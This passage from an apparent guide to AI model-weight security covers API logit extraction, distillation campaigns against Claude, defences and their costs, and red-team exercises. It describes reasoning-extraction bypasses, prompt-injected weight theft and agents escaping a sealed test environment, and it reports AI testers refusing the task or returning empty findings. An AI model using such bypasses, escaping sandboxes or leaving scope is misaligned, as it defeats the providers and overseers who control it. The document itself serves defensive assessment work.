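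Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four words and a hidden state of two numbers, *x* and *y*. Its last layer might score "cat" as *x*, "dog" as *y*, "fish" as *x* + *y* and "bird" as 2*x* − *y*. A customer who sees the four scores for several prompts will notice that "fish" always equals "cat" plus "dog", and that "bird" is always twice "cat" minus "dog". Two numbers determine all four, so the hidden width is 2, and the customer also knows the pattern in the last layer. The customer can't tell which two numbers the model uses, because a model that stored *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* instead could produce the same scores.

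The same principle applies to a real model, which may calculate 100,000 scores from a hidden state of a few thousand numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected lists of scores until every new list was a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists gave the width of the hidden state. Rounding errors blur this count, so the researchers looked for the point where the remaining variation suddenly shrank. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, that point came at 2,047.

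Commercial APIs did not return every score. OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called *logit bias*. The researchers combined the two features to reconstruct the full list in pieces. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and OpenAI confirmed the widths. They estimated that extracting the same layer from two GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it.

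OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several ways to do this, each of which would make the API somewhat less useful to honest users. The simplest is to remove logit bias, but developers use it to keep a model's output within a set format. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that use. Forbidding customers to combine logit bias with probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it.

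Even a successful attacker gets very little of the model. In the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, the last layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 262 million, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those don't combine their inputs as simply. They also saw no immediate practical use for the last layer itself, although its width gives a clue to the model's size, which companies often keep secret.

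Later work has not made recovering a whole model look any closer. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) worked out the cost of recovering more detail about the last layer, some of which the cheap method leaves undetermined. The queries would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002, more than $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. By a rough extrapolation, the calculation that follows the queries would take thousands of years for a model that size with their software. They also reported that OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider still returning probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

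An API that withholds token probabilities can still give away an approximation of the model's last layer if it ranks every token from most to least likely, as Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*. Returning only a short enough list of the top tokens prevents this.

Rankings can also help the defender. Almost every long ranking that a model produces is impossible for any other model, so if someone offers weights that they claim were stolen from a company, a handful of rankings from the company's API can show whether the weights are genuine. But the test works only for exact copies. After one training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, none of the full rankings matched, and storing the weights at lower precision also broke the match. If a thief had shrunk the model before copying it out, the stolen weights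 would fail the test and wrongly appear to be fake.

To check for parameter recovery, the assessor therefore lists every number that the API returns. They send requests to each endpoint, including old versions and those of cloud partners, and record any scores, probabilities and rankings, how many tokens they cover, and whether customers can adjust the scores. The organisation passes if no route returns long lists or lets a customer reconstruct them. The assessor can also try the width calculation on a model whose width the organisation knows. A wrong answer also counts as a pass, because a provider can disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues made a model of width 768 look as if it had a width of 1,024 by adding random noise along extra dimensions.

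### Distillation campaigns

Distillation needs only the text of the strong model's answers to train a weaker model, the *student*. The most useful answers include the strong model's reasoning, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result. The strong model can also grade the student's attempts, so that further training rewards the better ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

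The numbers then grew quickly. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). In its September misuse report, Anthropic put the figure for Alibaba at over 151 million between May and July and called it the largest such campaign it had measured. It also accused three companies that it had not named in February, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime, and made a new accusation against MiniMax over a reselling business.

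| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Total not published | |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Total not published | |
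| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Total not published | |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Total not published | |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods. Up to 5 June, the average was about 640,000 exchanges a day. Reaching 151 million by the end of July would have required an average of more than 2 million a day for eight weeks. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million, but Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing to the senators.

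The counts probably include some traffic that nobody used for training. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and in February it described resellers who mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot also secretly sent its own customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as its Kimi model's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the answers for training.

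Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies saw on their platforms. In February it said it had used metadata to trace requests to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This would be good evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic published only its conclusions. It also competes with the companies it accuses and has used the cases to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, so its totals are best read as an informed estimate by an interested party.

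Other American accounts also describe the practice as widespread. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have trained on its data without permission, and Google has described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Michael Kratsios, a US official, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

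On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that six Chinese companies had drawn billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

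Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in early 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the list of models may be right and the dates may be wrong. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic's account of the Moonshot campaign, from the same month, names only its Opus models. The agencies may have had other evidence.

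### How the accused replied

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary business on behalf of private companies.

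The accused companies have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Moonshot declined to comment on the September allegations, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not answer a request sent outside business hours (NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*). Alibaba had not answered questions from the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article also quoted Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Tian said that Anthropic wanted to kick away the ladder behind it.

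The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary. Anthropic distils its own models, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's openly published Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use. Anthropic's complaint is that the Chinese companies distilled its models without permission, using false identities, stolen cards and access from countries where it doesn't sell. An assessor doesn't have to decide who is in the right to check whether someone the organisation means to exclude can still collect answers in bulk, and at what cost.

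### The attacker's bill

The cost of a distillation campaign is roughly:

cost = (exchanges needed ÷ exchanges per account before a ban) × cost per account + price of the answers

The February total was 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts. Anthropic has not published what a fraudulent account costs. At an assumed $5 per account and 5 cents per answer, the accounts would cost $120,000 and the answers $800,000. The table shows how the bill changes when a defence changes one part of the formula.

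| Situation | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts | Price of answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24,000 | $120,000 | $800,000 | $920,000 |
| Identity checks raise the cost of an account to $50 | 24,000 | $1.2 million | $800,000 | $2 million |
| Bans come after a tenth as many exchanges | 240,000 | $1.2 million | $800,000 | $2 million |
| Both of these defences | 240,000 | $12 million | $800,000 | $12.8 million |
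| The student needs three times as many answers | 72,000 | $360,000 | $2.4 million | $2.8 million |
| Starting point, with stolen cards or keys paying for the answers | 24,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |

Identity checks and faster bans each roughly double the attacker's bill, but together multiply it by 14. A company that has invested heavily in one would probably gain more from improving the other. Payment fraud matters just as much, because the ordinary price of the answers is 87 per cent of the attacker's bill at the starting point, and a stolen card removes that cost. The American agencies also describe companies cutting costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

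A bill of $12.8 million is beyond the budget of RAND's OC4 attacker. But a distiller is usually a company that wants to sell a model, and it will pay as long as the answers cost less than getting equally good training data some other way. Small campaigns are also hard to deter by raising their cost. With the strongest defences in the table, 100,000 exchanges, the size of the Google case, would cost about $80,000, which OC3 could easily afford but OC2 could not. The formula leaves out staff and network costs, so the true bill is somewhat higher.

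The number of exchanges a student model needs is the least certain figure. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If 2 million were enough, every total in the table would fall by seven-eighths.

### Making accounts scarcer

*Identity checks* make accounts harder for attackers to get. Anthropic strengthened them first for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most. It can also require the owner of any account with suspicious activity to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. The check takes an honest customer a few minutes and some personal information. To test how much it hinders a fraudster, the assessor can have testers open accounts with the organisation's permission, using prepaid cards and new email addresses, and record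 how many stay open. The testers should also try existing accounts, because an attacker can buy those from real people who have passed the check.

*Rate limits* cap how much each account may use. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 each. Under a limit of 200 a day, the campaign would have needed about 15,000 accounts to keep up that volume, but a software engineer who runs a coding agent all day might also hit the limit. A limit raises the attacker's cost per exchange only if bans depend on how long an account has been active. If a ban typically comes after three days, each account yields 600 exchanges under the limit instead of about 2,600. If bans depend on the number of requests, the limit only slows the campaign.

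Accounts that look ordinary individually may look odd together. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also described hundreds of accounts sending variations of a single prompt, tens of thousands of times in total. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the American agencies list further signs, including activity without idle periods, new subscriptions that immediately reach maximum use, and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

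Linking accounts lets a provider ban them all at once, which is much more expensive for the attacker than losing them one by one. But even a mass ban may not stop the attacker. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A provider should therefore measure how much suspicious traffic returns in the weeks after a ban, as well as how many accounts it closed.

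Detection also depends on what the provider can see. Some business customers have *zero data retention* agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts. Anthropic found that a platform for researchers in countries it doesn't serve had used a service with zero data retention to hide what its users asked. The proxy networks spread their requests over Anthropic's API and several cloud companies, so nobody sees all the traffic. Bloomberg, as cited by Music Business Worldwide, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. Anthropic says antitrust rules make this difficult.

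The assessor can measure the yield per account directly. With a senior manager's consent, testers open 50 accounts and use them to collect harmless answers in several ways. If the provider bans 40 accounts after an average of 500 exchanges, and the other ten are still working after 5,000 each, the 50 accounts have yielded 70,000 exchanges. That is at least 1,400 per account, since ten are still running. A real distiller would copy whatever the surviving ten had in common. The testers should repeat the exercise on every cloud platform that sells the model, and the report should give the cheapest route, since an attacker would choose it.

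False alarms harm honest customers much more than the other measures do. Suppose 5,000 of a million accounts are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.5 per cent of the rest. It flags 4,500 fraudsters and 4,975 honest customers. Most companies would not accept banning them all, but asking them all for identification might be reasonable. So an assessor who is told that a detector is 90 per cent accurate should ask how many of the flagged accounts turned out to be honest, and what happened to them.

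### Making answers less useful

A provider can also try to make each answer less useful for training a student model. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, and Anthropic's API stores the full version. The API returns a reference to the stored reasoning, so a customer's software can continue the conversation without receiving the reasoning itself.

Several companies found ways round this. Anthropic says that Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn the references back into the full text. That is partly an authorisation flaw, because the API accepted a reference outside the conversation it came from. An assessor can test for it by presenting a reference in another session and from another customer's account,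 much as in the two-account test.

A low average bypass rate is weak evidence of protection, because attackers can reuse the few techniques that work. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If only 1 per cent had worked, that would still have been more than 120 techniques. The measures that matter are the best technique's success rate when repeated and how long the provider takes to block it.

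With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped customers from editing earlier parts of conversations that include reasoning, because attackers had used such edits to expose the reasoning. The rule applies only to new API accounts, presumably to avoid breaking existing customers' software. This makes older accounts more valuable to fraudsters, so an assessor should ask how many accounts are still exempt and when the exemption ends. The rule may also stop developers from shortening old messages to save money, which is a legitimate use.

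Anthropic has not published how much worse a student model learns from summarised reasoning, and neither of its 2026 accounts compares students trained with and without any of its defences. The best public evidence comes from what attackers did. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable but gave up after the safeguards on that subject degraded the attempt. According to Anthropic, Zhipu then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because it judged their safeguards weaker. This suggests that a strong filter on one subject works, and that a provider's least protected model on sale sets the level of protection, at least for skills that model also has.

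An organisation can run the missing experiment itself with a small open model as the student. Suppose the student scores 40 per cent on a reasoning test before distillation, 60 per cent after training on 50,000 answers with full reasoning, and 52 per cent after training on 50,000 answers with summarised reasoning. The summaries have preserved 60 per cent of the gain. If the student reaches 60 per cent after training on 150,000 answers with summaries, the defence has tripled the number of exchanges needed, and that factor can be used in the cost formula. Each version needs several training runs because a student's score can vary by a few points between runs. Testers should also apply the best known bypass to the defended model, or the result will apply only to distillers who make little effort to get around the defence.

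Summarising the model's reasoning doesn't help against a distiller who uses the model as a grader. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to mark answers against a list of criteria, and in September it reported that Zhipu and Xiaomi had used Claude to judge the quality of training data. A grade is a few characters long, so there is hardly any reasoning to hide. The experiment should therefore include a student that learns from grades alone.

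The American agencies recommend more aggressive measures against suspected distillers, according to Help Net Security. Providers can vary their answers, limit how deeply the model reasons, make its style inconsistent, or quietly switch the account to a weaker model. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies check the quality of answers to detect these countermeasures, so the provider may benefit only briefly before the distiller moves to another account.

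Secrecy makes these measures risky for honest customers. In the detector example, 4,975 of them would get worse answers without knowing it, and could not appeal. A hospital or an engineering firm might rely on those answers. It seems reasonable to reserve silent changes for accounts that a human investigator has linked to a known campaign, and to use open measures, such as identity checks, for the rest. The assessor should ask how many accounts received altered answers in the past year, how many of those turned out to be honest, and how the organisation found out.

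A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which the provider can detect in a long enough text. It doesn't prevent anyone from training on the text, but the pattern may carry over to the student and provide evidence afterwards. The rankings and other signatures in a model's scores can't provide this evidence, because they come from that model's weights and a student has its own. To test a watermark, the organisation trains one student on watermarked answers and another on ordinary text, and checks whether its detector can tell the two students apart. It should then repeat the test with watermarked answers as a tenth of the training data, and again after another model has reworded them. A watermark that is detected only in the easiest of these tests is unlikely to identify a distiller who mixes sources or cleans up the data, as Anthropic says Zhipu did.

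### Conversations that other people sell

Some distillers never contact the provider. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from apps and routing services that passed on users' requests and kept copies. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. Because the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect conversations.

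Identity checks and rate limits do little against this trade when the users are real people with ordinary questions. Tom's Hardware points out that this makes the practice very hard to stop. The cost of accounts drops out of the cost formula, and the price of the answers becomes whatever the vendor charges. The trade also harms the users, because the transcripts may contain their names, company documents and passwords.

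A provider has some influence over the services that resell its model with permission. The assessor can ask whether their contracts forbid storing and selling conversations, whether the provider has ever inspected a reseller, and what happened to any that broke the rule. Staff can also test the most popular services, authorised or not, by sending conversations containing canary credentials through each one. If someone later tries to use a credential, the service has probably stored the conversation and sold or leaked it. If nobody does, that is much weaker evidence that the service kept the conversations private, because a company that buys transcripts for training has no reason to try the passwords in them.

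## Running the red-team exercise

Storage, the build pipeline, outside software, staff access and the API each have their own tests, but a thief can combine small weaknesses in more than one of them. A red-team exercise looks for such combinations in the live organisation. Banks have done this for years. The Bank of England has run its programme, CBEST, since 2014, according to its 2024 guide for participating firms, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The ECB has a similar framework, TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires some financial firms to run these tests at least every three years, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2025) explains. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules, which closely follow TIBER-EU and limit the duty to firms whose size and risk justify it.

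| Phase | CBEST | TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation: scope, contracts, choice of testers | About 6 weeks | Up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence: who would attack, and how | About 10 weeks | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Attack | About 14 weeks, with planning | 2 to 3 weeks of planning, then at least 12 weeks |
| Reports, debrief, repair plan | About 4 weeks | Up to 10 weeks, then up to 8 more once the authority has checked the reports |

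The Bank of England says the average CBEST exercise takes nine to 12 months. An AI developer could reasonably shorten the preparation, since much of a bank's paperwork is for its regulator, but it shouldn't shorten the attack. Under an egress limit of 10 megabits per second, moving a 1-terabyte decoy out once takes more than nine days, so a two-week exercise would leave time for only one attempt.

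### Choosing the attacker and the goal

The organisation first decides which class of attacker the testers will imitate, and the choice should match its own claim.

In finance, an outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and proposes scenarios, and the bank picks at least three. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) lists a compromised supplier, social engineering and a malicious insider as the most frequent scenarios that year. All three suit an AI developer, and the Mercor breach and the Ding case are obvious models for the supplier and insider scenarios. The EU rules also let one scenario rest on a threat nobody has yet seen, which is more useful to AI developers than to banks because so few thefts of weights are public. One such scenario could be an AI agent that reads a hidden instruction and copies a weight file using its owner's permissions.

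TIBER-EU's scenarios have to cover loss of service, corrupted data and loss of secrets. An AI developer has good reason to use all three scenarios to test for theft, because it can restore a service but can't recall a stolen model.

Testers call each goal a *flag*. A good flag is specific enough that everyone can tell when the testers have reached it, such as "Move this 1-terabyte decoy weight file to a server outside the company before staff stop the transfer." "Test our weight security" is too vague. Smaller flags along the way, such as running code on a machine that loads weights, reading the decoy, and getting a tenth of it out, make it possible to report how far the testers got if they stall.

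### Permission, secrecy and stop rules

The testers need written permission for every system they may touch, from someone entitled to give it. In Britain, testers without it could break the Computer Misuse Act, so a CBEST exercise can't go ahead until the firm confirms that the contracts are in place. For an AI developer, permission is usually hardest to get from the cloud companies that hold copies of its weights. The ECB recommends that firms include a right to test in their supplier contracts. Without that right, those machines are out of scope, and the assessor has to say so in the report.

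The EU rules forbid testers from destroying equipment, deliberately interrupting critical services, altering data in an uncontrolled way, attacking systems outside the scope or disclosing the results without permission. TIBER-EU contracts also forbid blackmail and threatening or bribing staff. The ban on bribery is sensible, but it leaves one of the more plausible ways to steal a model untested. Under CBEST, testers instead simulate a dishonest insider, if necessary with the help of staff and with real user profiles and devices.

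An AI developer needs some stop rules that banks don't:

- If testers find that they can read the real weights, they record how, tell the control team (the few insiders who manage the test) and go no further. They never copy the real file.
- Testers stay off machines in the middle of a long training run unless the control team agrees, since a crash could cost weeks of work.
- If anyone finds signs of a real intruder, the exercise pauses.

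At least two people with the power to halt everything should be reachable at any hour.

The secrecy matters because security staff who expect an attack watch more closely than usual. The control team should be as small as possible but senior enough that serious alarms reach it, so its members can stop colleagues from calling the police about a staged theft. They may start to attribute every alarm to the testers, which would give a real thief cover. The testers should therefore keep a running log of what they do and from which addresses, and the control team should check each alarm against it. The company treats any alarm without a match as real.

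The organisation can also rig a test. In CBEST, testers are responsible for telling the regulator if a firm leaves weak systems out of the scope, tips off its security staff or presses the testers to soften their report. An AI developer that commissions its own exercise has no regulator to tell, which is probably the biggest gap when it borrows the banks' method. It can partly fill that gap by letting the testers contact the board directly. CREST, which certifies CBEST testers, has published guidance that also works without a regulator. Whoever oversees the exercise can use it to judge whether the exercise covered the agreed scope, used qualified people and credible intelligence, and produced the reports needed for repairs.

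### Starting outside or assuming a breach

If testers start outside and spend 12 weeks failing to get in, the company learns about its outer defences but not about its two-person rule or egress limit. In an assumed-breach exercise, testers start with a foothold, such as a researcher's laptop, and spend all their time on the inner controls. The Bank of England has found this kind of scenario valuable because defences inside a network may be thinner than at its edge.

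| | Start outside | Assumed breach |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The whole route, including whether staff notice the break-in | The controls between an ordinary account and the weights |
| Main weakness | Testers may use up their time at the edge | Gives no evidence on how hard it is to get the foothold |
| Best suited to | Claims about OC1 and OC2 | Claims about OC3 and above, and about insiders |

Even amateurs can get in with exposed credentials, so any large developer should expect an attacker to gain a foothold eventually. If the budget allows only one kind of exercise, an assumed-breach test, in which the red team starts with some internal access, is usually the better choice.

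The banks' rules allow a compromise called a *leg-up*. Testers start outside, and if they miss the deadline for a milestone, the control team gives them the access or information they were missing. The ECB rules out leg-ups that hand over the flag or switch off a control, and it wants every leg-up recorded. Testers can also have network diagrams that a patient attacker would eventually have found, so they don't waste weeks looking for them.

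If the testers took the decoy after two leg-ups, for example, the assessor should ask whether the attacker class in question could have got each one without help. A state could probably obtain a staff login, but it is less clear whether it could obtain the login of one of four storage administrators.

### Recording the attempt

Testers log each action with its time, machine and method, and report to the control team at least weekly. Afterwards the assessor compares this log with the security staff's records to find what share of the actions anyone noticed and how long detection and containment took. Without a log, testers are more likely to forget failed attempts, which matter as much as successes because they show which controls held.

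If the security staff catch the testers in week three, the defence has worked and the report should say so, but stopping there would be wasteful. Under the EU rules, the exercise can continue if the authority's test managers agree, though it should be run in the open only as a last resort. In one version, "catch-and-release", testers continue the scenario, get caught and then resume. The assessor should separately mark everything that happens after the testers are caught, because staff who know about a test no longer behave normally.

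Testers may also find a security hole too serious to leave open until the report is finished. The company should fix it immediately. The testers can then continue as if it were still open, provided they record this in the log.

### AI models as testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Everyone had a student's account, so the test was close to an assumed breach. The better of two versions of the study's own agent, ARTEMIS, made nine valid findings and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. Newer models have overtaken the 2025 models the agents used, so the study probably understates what AI testers can do today.

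The study shows the risk of relying on one tester. Its ten participants found 49 different weaknesses between them, but nobody found more than 13, and most were found by only one or two people each. A company that had hired any one of the ten would have missed at least 73 per cent of the weaknesses.

At those prices, $60,000 buys 100 ten-hour attempts by a human or 333 by an agent. If every attempt fails, the 3/*n* upper bound on the bypass rate is 3 per cent for the human and 0.9 per cent for the agent. Part of that improvement is illusory unless the agent runs use several different models or instructions, because repeated runs of one model, like repeated attempts by one team, aren't independent.

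Supervision also costs money. Lin and colleagues had a person watching the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while someone from the university's IT department watched the network. If a watcher costs $60 an hour and follows one agent, the agent costs $78 an hour in total, more than the human tester. If the watcher can follow six agents, the total drops to $28 per agent. The agents that escaped OpenAI's sealed test environment are a good reason not to save money by cutting supervision. Network blocks should keep an AI tester inside the agreed scope, since it may not follow an instruction to stay there.

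False alarms also take up time, because a person has to reproduce each finding before it goes into an assessment. In the study, 18 per cent of the better agent's reports were wrong, as were 45 per cent of the other version's. Most of the humans made no false reports.

An AI tester can also report no weaknesses because it did little or no testing. Claude Code and another agent refused the task, a third got stuck early, and all three finished with no findings. An assessor should accept "no weaknesses found" only with a record of what the agent attempted. That record is sensitive because it can show how to reach the weights, and if the agent runs on another company's model, it may end up on a competitor's servers.

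The university's IT staff knew about the study, so it measured how many weaknesses the testers found, not whether defenders would have noticed the testers. Hundreds of parallel attempts would be conspicuous on a live network. It makes sense to measure bypass rates by running many agents on a test copy of the system, and to measure detection with a few careful testers on the live one.

### Debrief, repair and retest

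Under the EU timetable, the testers have four weeks after the attack ends to write their report, and the security staff have ten weeks to compare it, step by step, with their own records. Within the same ten weeks, both sides replay the exercise together and then try out what they had no time for, which the rules call *purple teaming*. In CBEST, the testers also give an opinion on what they could have done with more time and money. An assessor should ask for this, even though it is only an opinion, because real attackers have more of both.

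An AI developer should depart from the banks' practice on one point, the timing of the cleanup. The ECB prefers testers to wait until after the replay to clean up, which may leave their backdoors in place and stolen passwords working for weeks. That is a needless risk near a weight store. The company can save copies of the affected machines for the replay, then remove all the testers' access on the day the attack ends. It also has to guard the testers' report about as well as the weights, because the report amounts to instructions for stealing them.

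The repair plan lists each weakness with its root cause, the person responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of leaving it unrepaired. The Bank of England wants firms to check that repairs reduce their exposure, not just that they were made. The direct way to check is to have the testers repeat the route that worked and then try a variation, because engineers often block the exact step in the report and leave a similar one open. If testers used one forgotten automated account, the retest should include the others.

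The Bank of England also presses firms to change testers between exercises. Lin and colleagues' results support this, since different testers found different things. The three-year interval suits AI developers less well, because a company that trains and releases several models in that time will have rebuilt much of what the exercise tested. A yearly exercise, with an extra one after any big change to where the weights are kept, seems more reasonable.

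### A worked assessment

Larkfield is an invented AI developer, and its figures are invented too. It has 600 staff and a 1-terabyte model, and it claims it can stop an OC3 attacker. An assessor checks its documents and settings. Six testers then spend 14 weeks on an assumed breach, starting from a researcher's laptop. They run the repeated attempts on a test copy of the system, with a decoy in place of the weights.

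| Defence | Checklist item | Claimed | Evidence found | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | The inventory lists every copy | Met | 12 copies listed; a separate search found 14 | An ordinary research account could open both extra copies |
| Weight storage | Staff stop a large outgoing transfer in time | Met | 10-megabit cap on every known exit; alarm switched on | In 5 of 10 attempts, a decoy shrunk to a quarter of its size got out whole |
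| Build pipeline | Only reviewed code reaches machines that load weights | Met | Rule switched on, with an exception for urgent fixes | 6 of 20 unreviewed changes ran |
| Build pipeline | Build records survive deletion | Partly met | Copies go to a second system with the same administrators | An administrator's account deleted both sets |
| Outside software | Machines install only approved packages | Met | Complete lock files on build machines; none on 9 of 40 research machines | Build machines refused the planted package; the 9 research machines installed it |
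| Inside access | Nobody can read the weights alone | Met | Approval settings on; three months of logs match the approvals | 4 of 20 solo attempts read the decoy |
| Inside access | Nobody can take over an account by phoning the help desk | Met | Every employee has a security key; staff can replace a "lost" one by phone | 1 of 10 calls gave the testers an administrator's account |
| API | A customer can't reach another customer's data | Met | Clean penetration test last year | All 90 attempts failed |

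Larkfield claimed to meet seven of the eight items. The tests fully support one, the API item.

The logs on solo access were accurate, but they were clean only because nobody had yet tried the backup system's account, which can read the weights without approval. The testers' four successes all came through that account. The transfer alarm worked, but four of the five decoys that got out left on a Friday evening. The shrunken decoy takes about 56 hours to transfer at 10 megabits a second, so the transfer had finished before anybody looked at the alarm on Monday. Larkfield could fix that with a weekend rota, which is cheaper than any new software.

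### One path through three controls

The testers' best route at Larkfield passes three of these controls. They put unreviewed code on a machine that loads the weights (bypass rate 0.3), read the file without a second person (0.2), and move it out before staff react (0.5). If the controls fail independently, the whole path succeeds

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 per cent of the time.

But one kind of administrator account at Larkfield can approve code, grant the second approval and silence the transfer alarm. Suppose the thief takes over such an account 10 per cent of the time, in line with the one successful call in ten. The path then always succeeds in those cases, and in the other 90 per cent the thief still has the 3 per cent chance:

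0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.127, or about 12.7 per cent.

The shared account makes theft about four times as likely, though none of the three controls is weaker. It also changes which repairs are worth paying for.

| Repair | Path succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 12.7% |
| Halve the bypass rate of the transfer alarm | 11.4% |
| Halve all three bypass rates | 10.3% |
| Give each control its own administrator account, each taken over independently 10% of the time | 5.7% |
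| Keep the shared account but cut takeovers to 2% | 4.9% |

Halving all three bypass rates would be a large, expensive programme and would help less than a stricter help desk. Testing each control separately would not have revealed this. For any important attack path, it is therefore worth asking which single account, machine or supplier could defeat every control on it.

Controls can also fail together because some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose the skilled half of attackers get past the three controls at rates of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.8, and the other half at rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. But the skilled half succeed 14 per cent of the time and the others hardly ever, so the path succeeds about 7 per cent of the time even without the shared account.

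The decimals also don't deserve much trust. One success in ten calls to the help desk is compatible with a true rate of almost 40 per cent, which would take the path to about 41 per cent. The 0.2 describes a thief who doesn't yet know about the backup account. A thief who does will get past that control nearly every time, which raises the 3 per cent to 15. The arithmetic is useful mainly for comparing repairs.

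Attackers and testers can both use cheap AI agents, so a path that looked safe when an attempt took weeks of skilled work may no longer be safe. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success, 23 independent attempts give a thief an even chance of succeeding at least once.

### What an exercise cannot show

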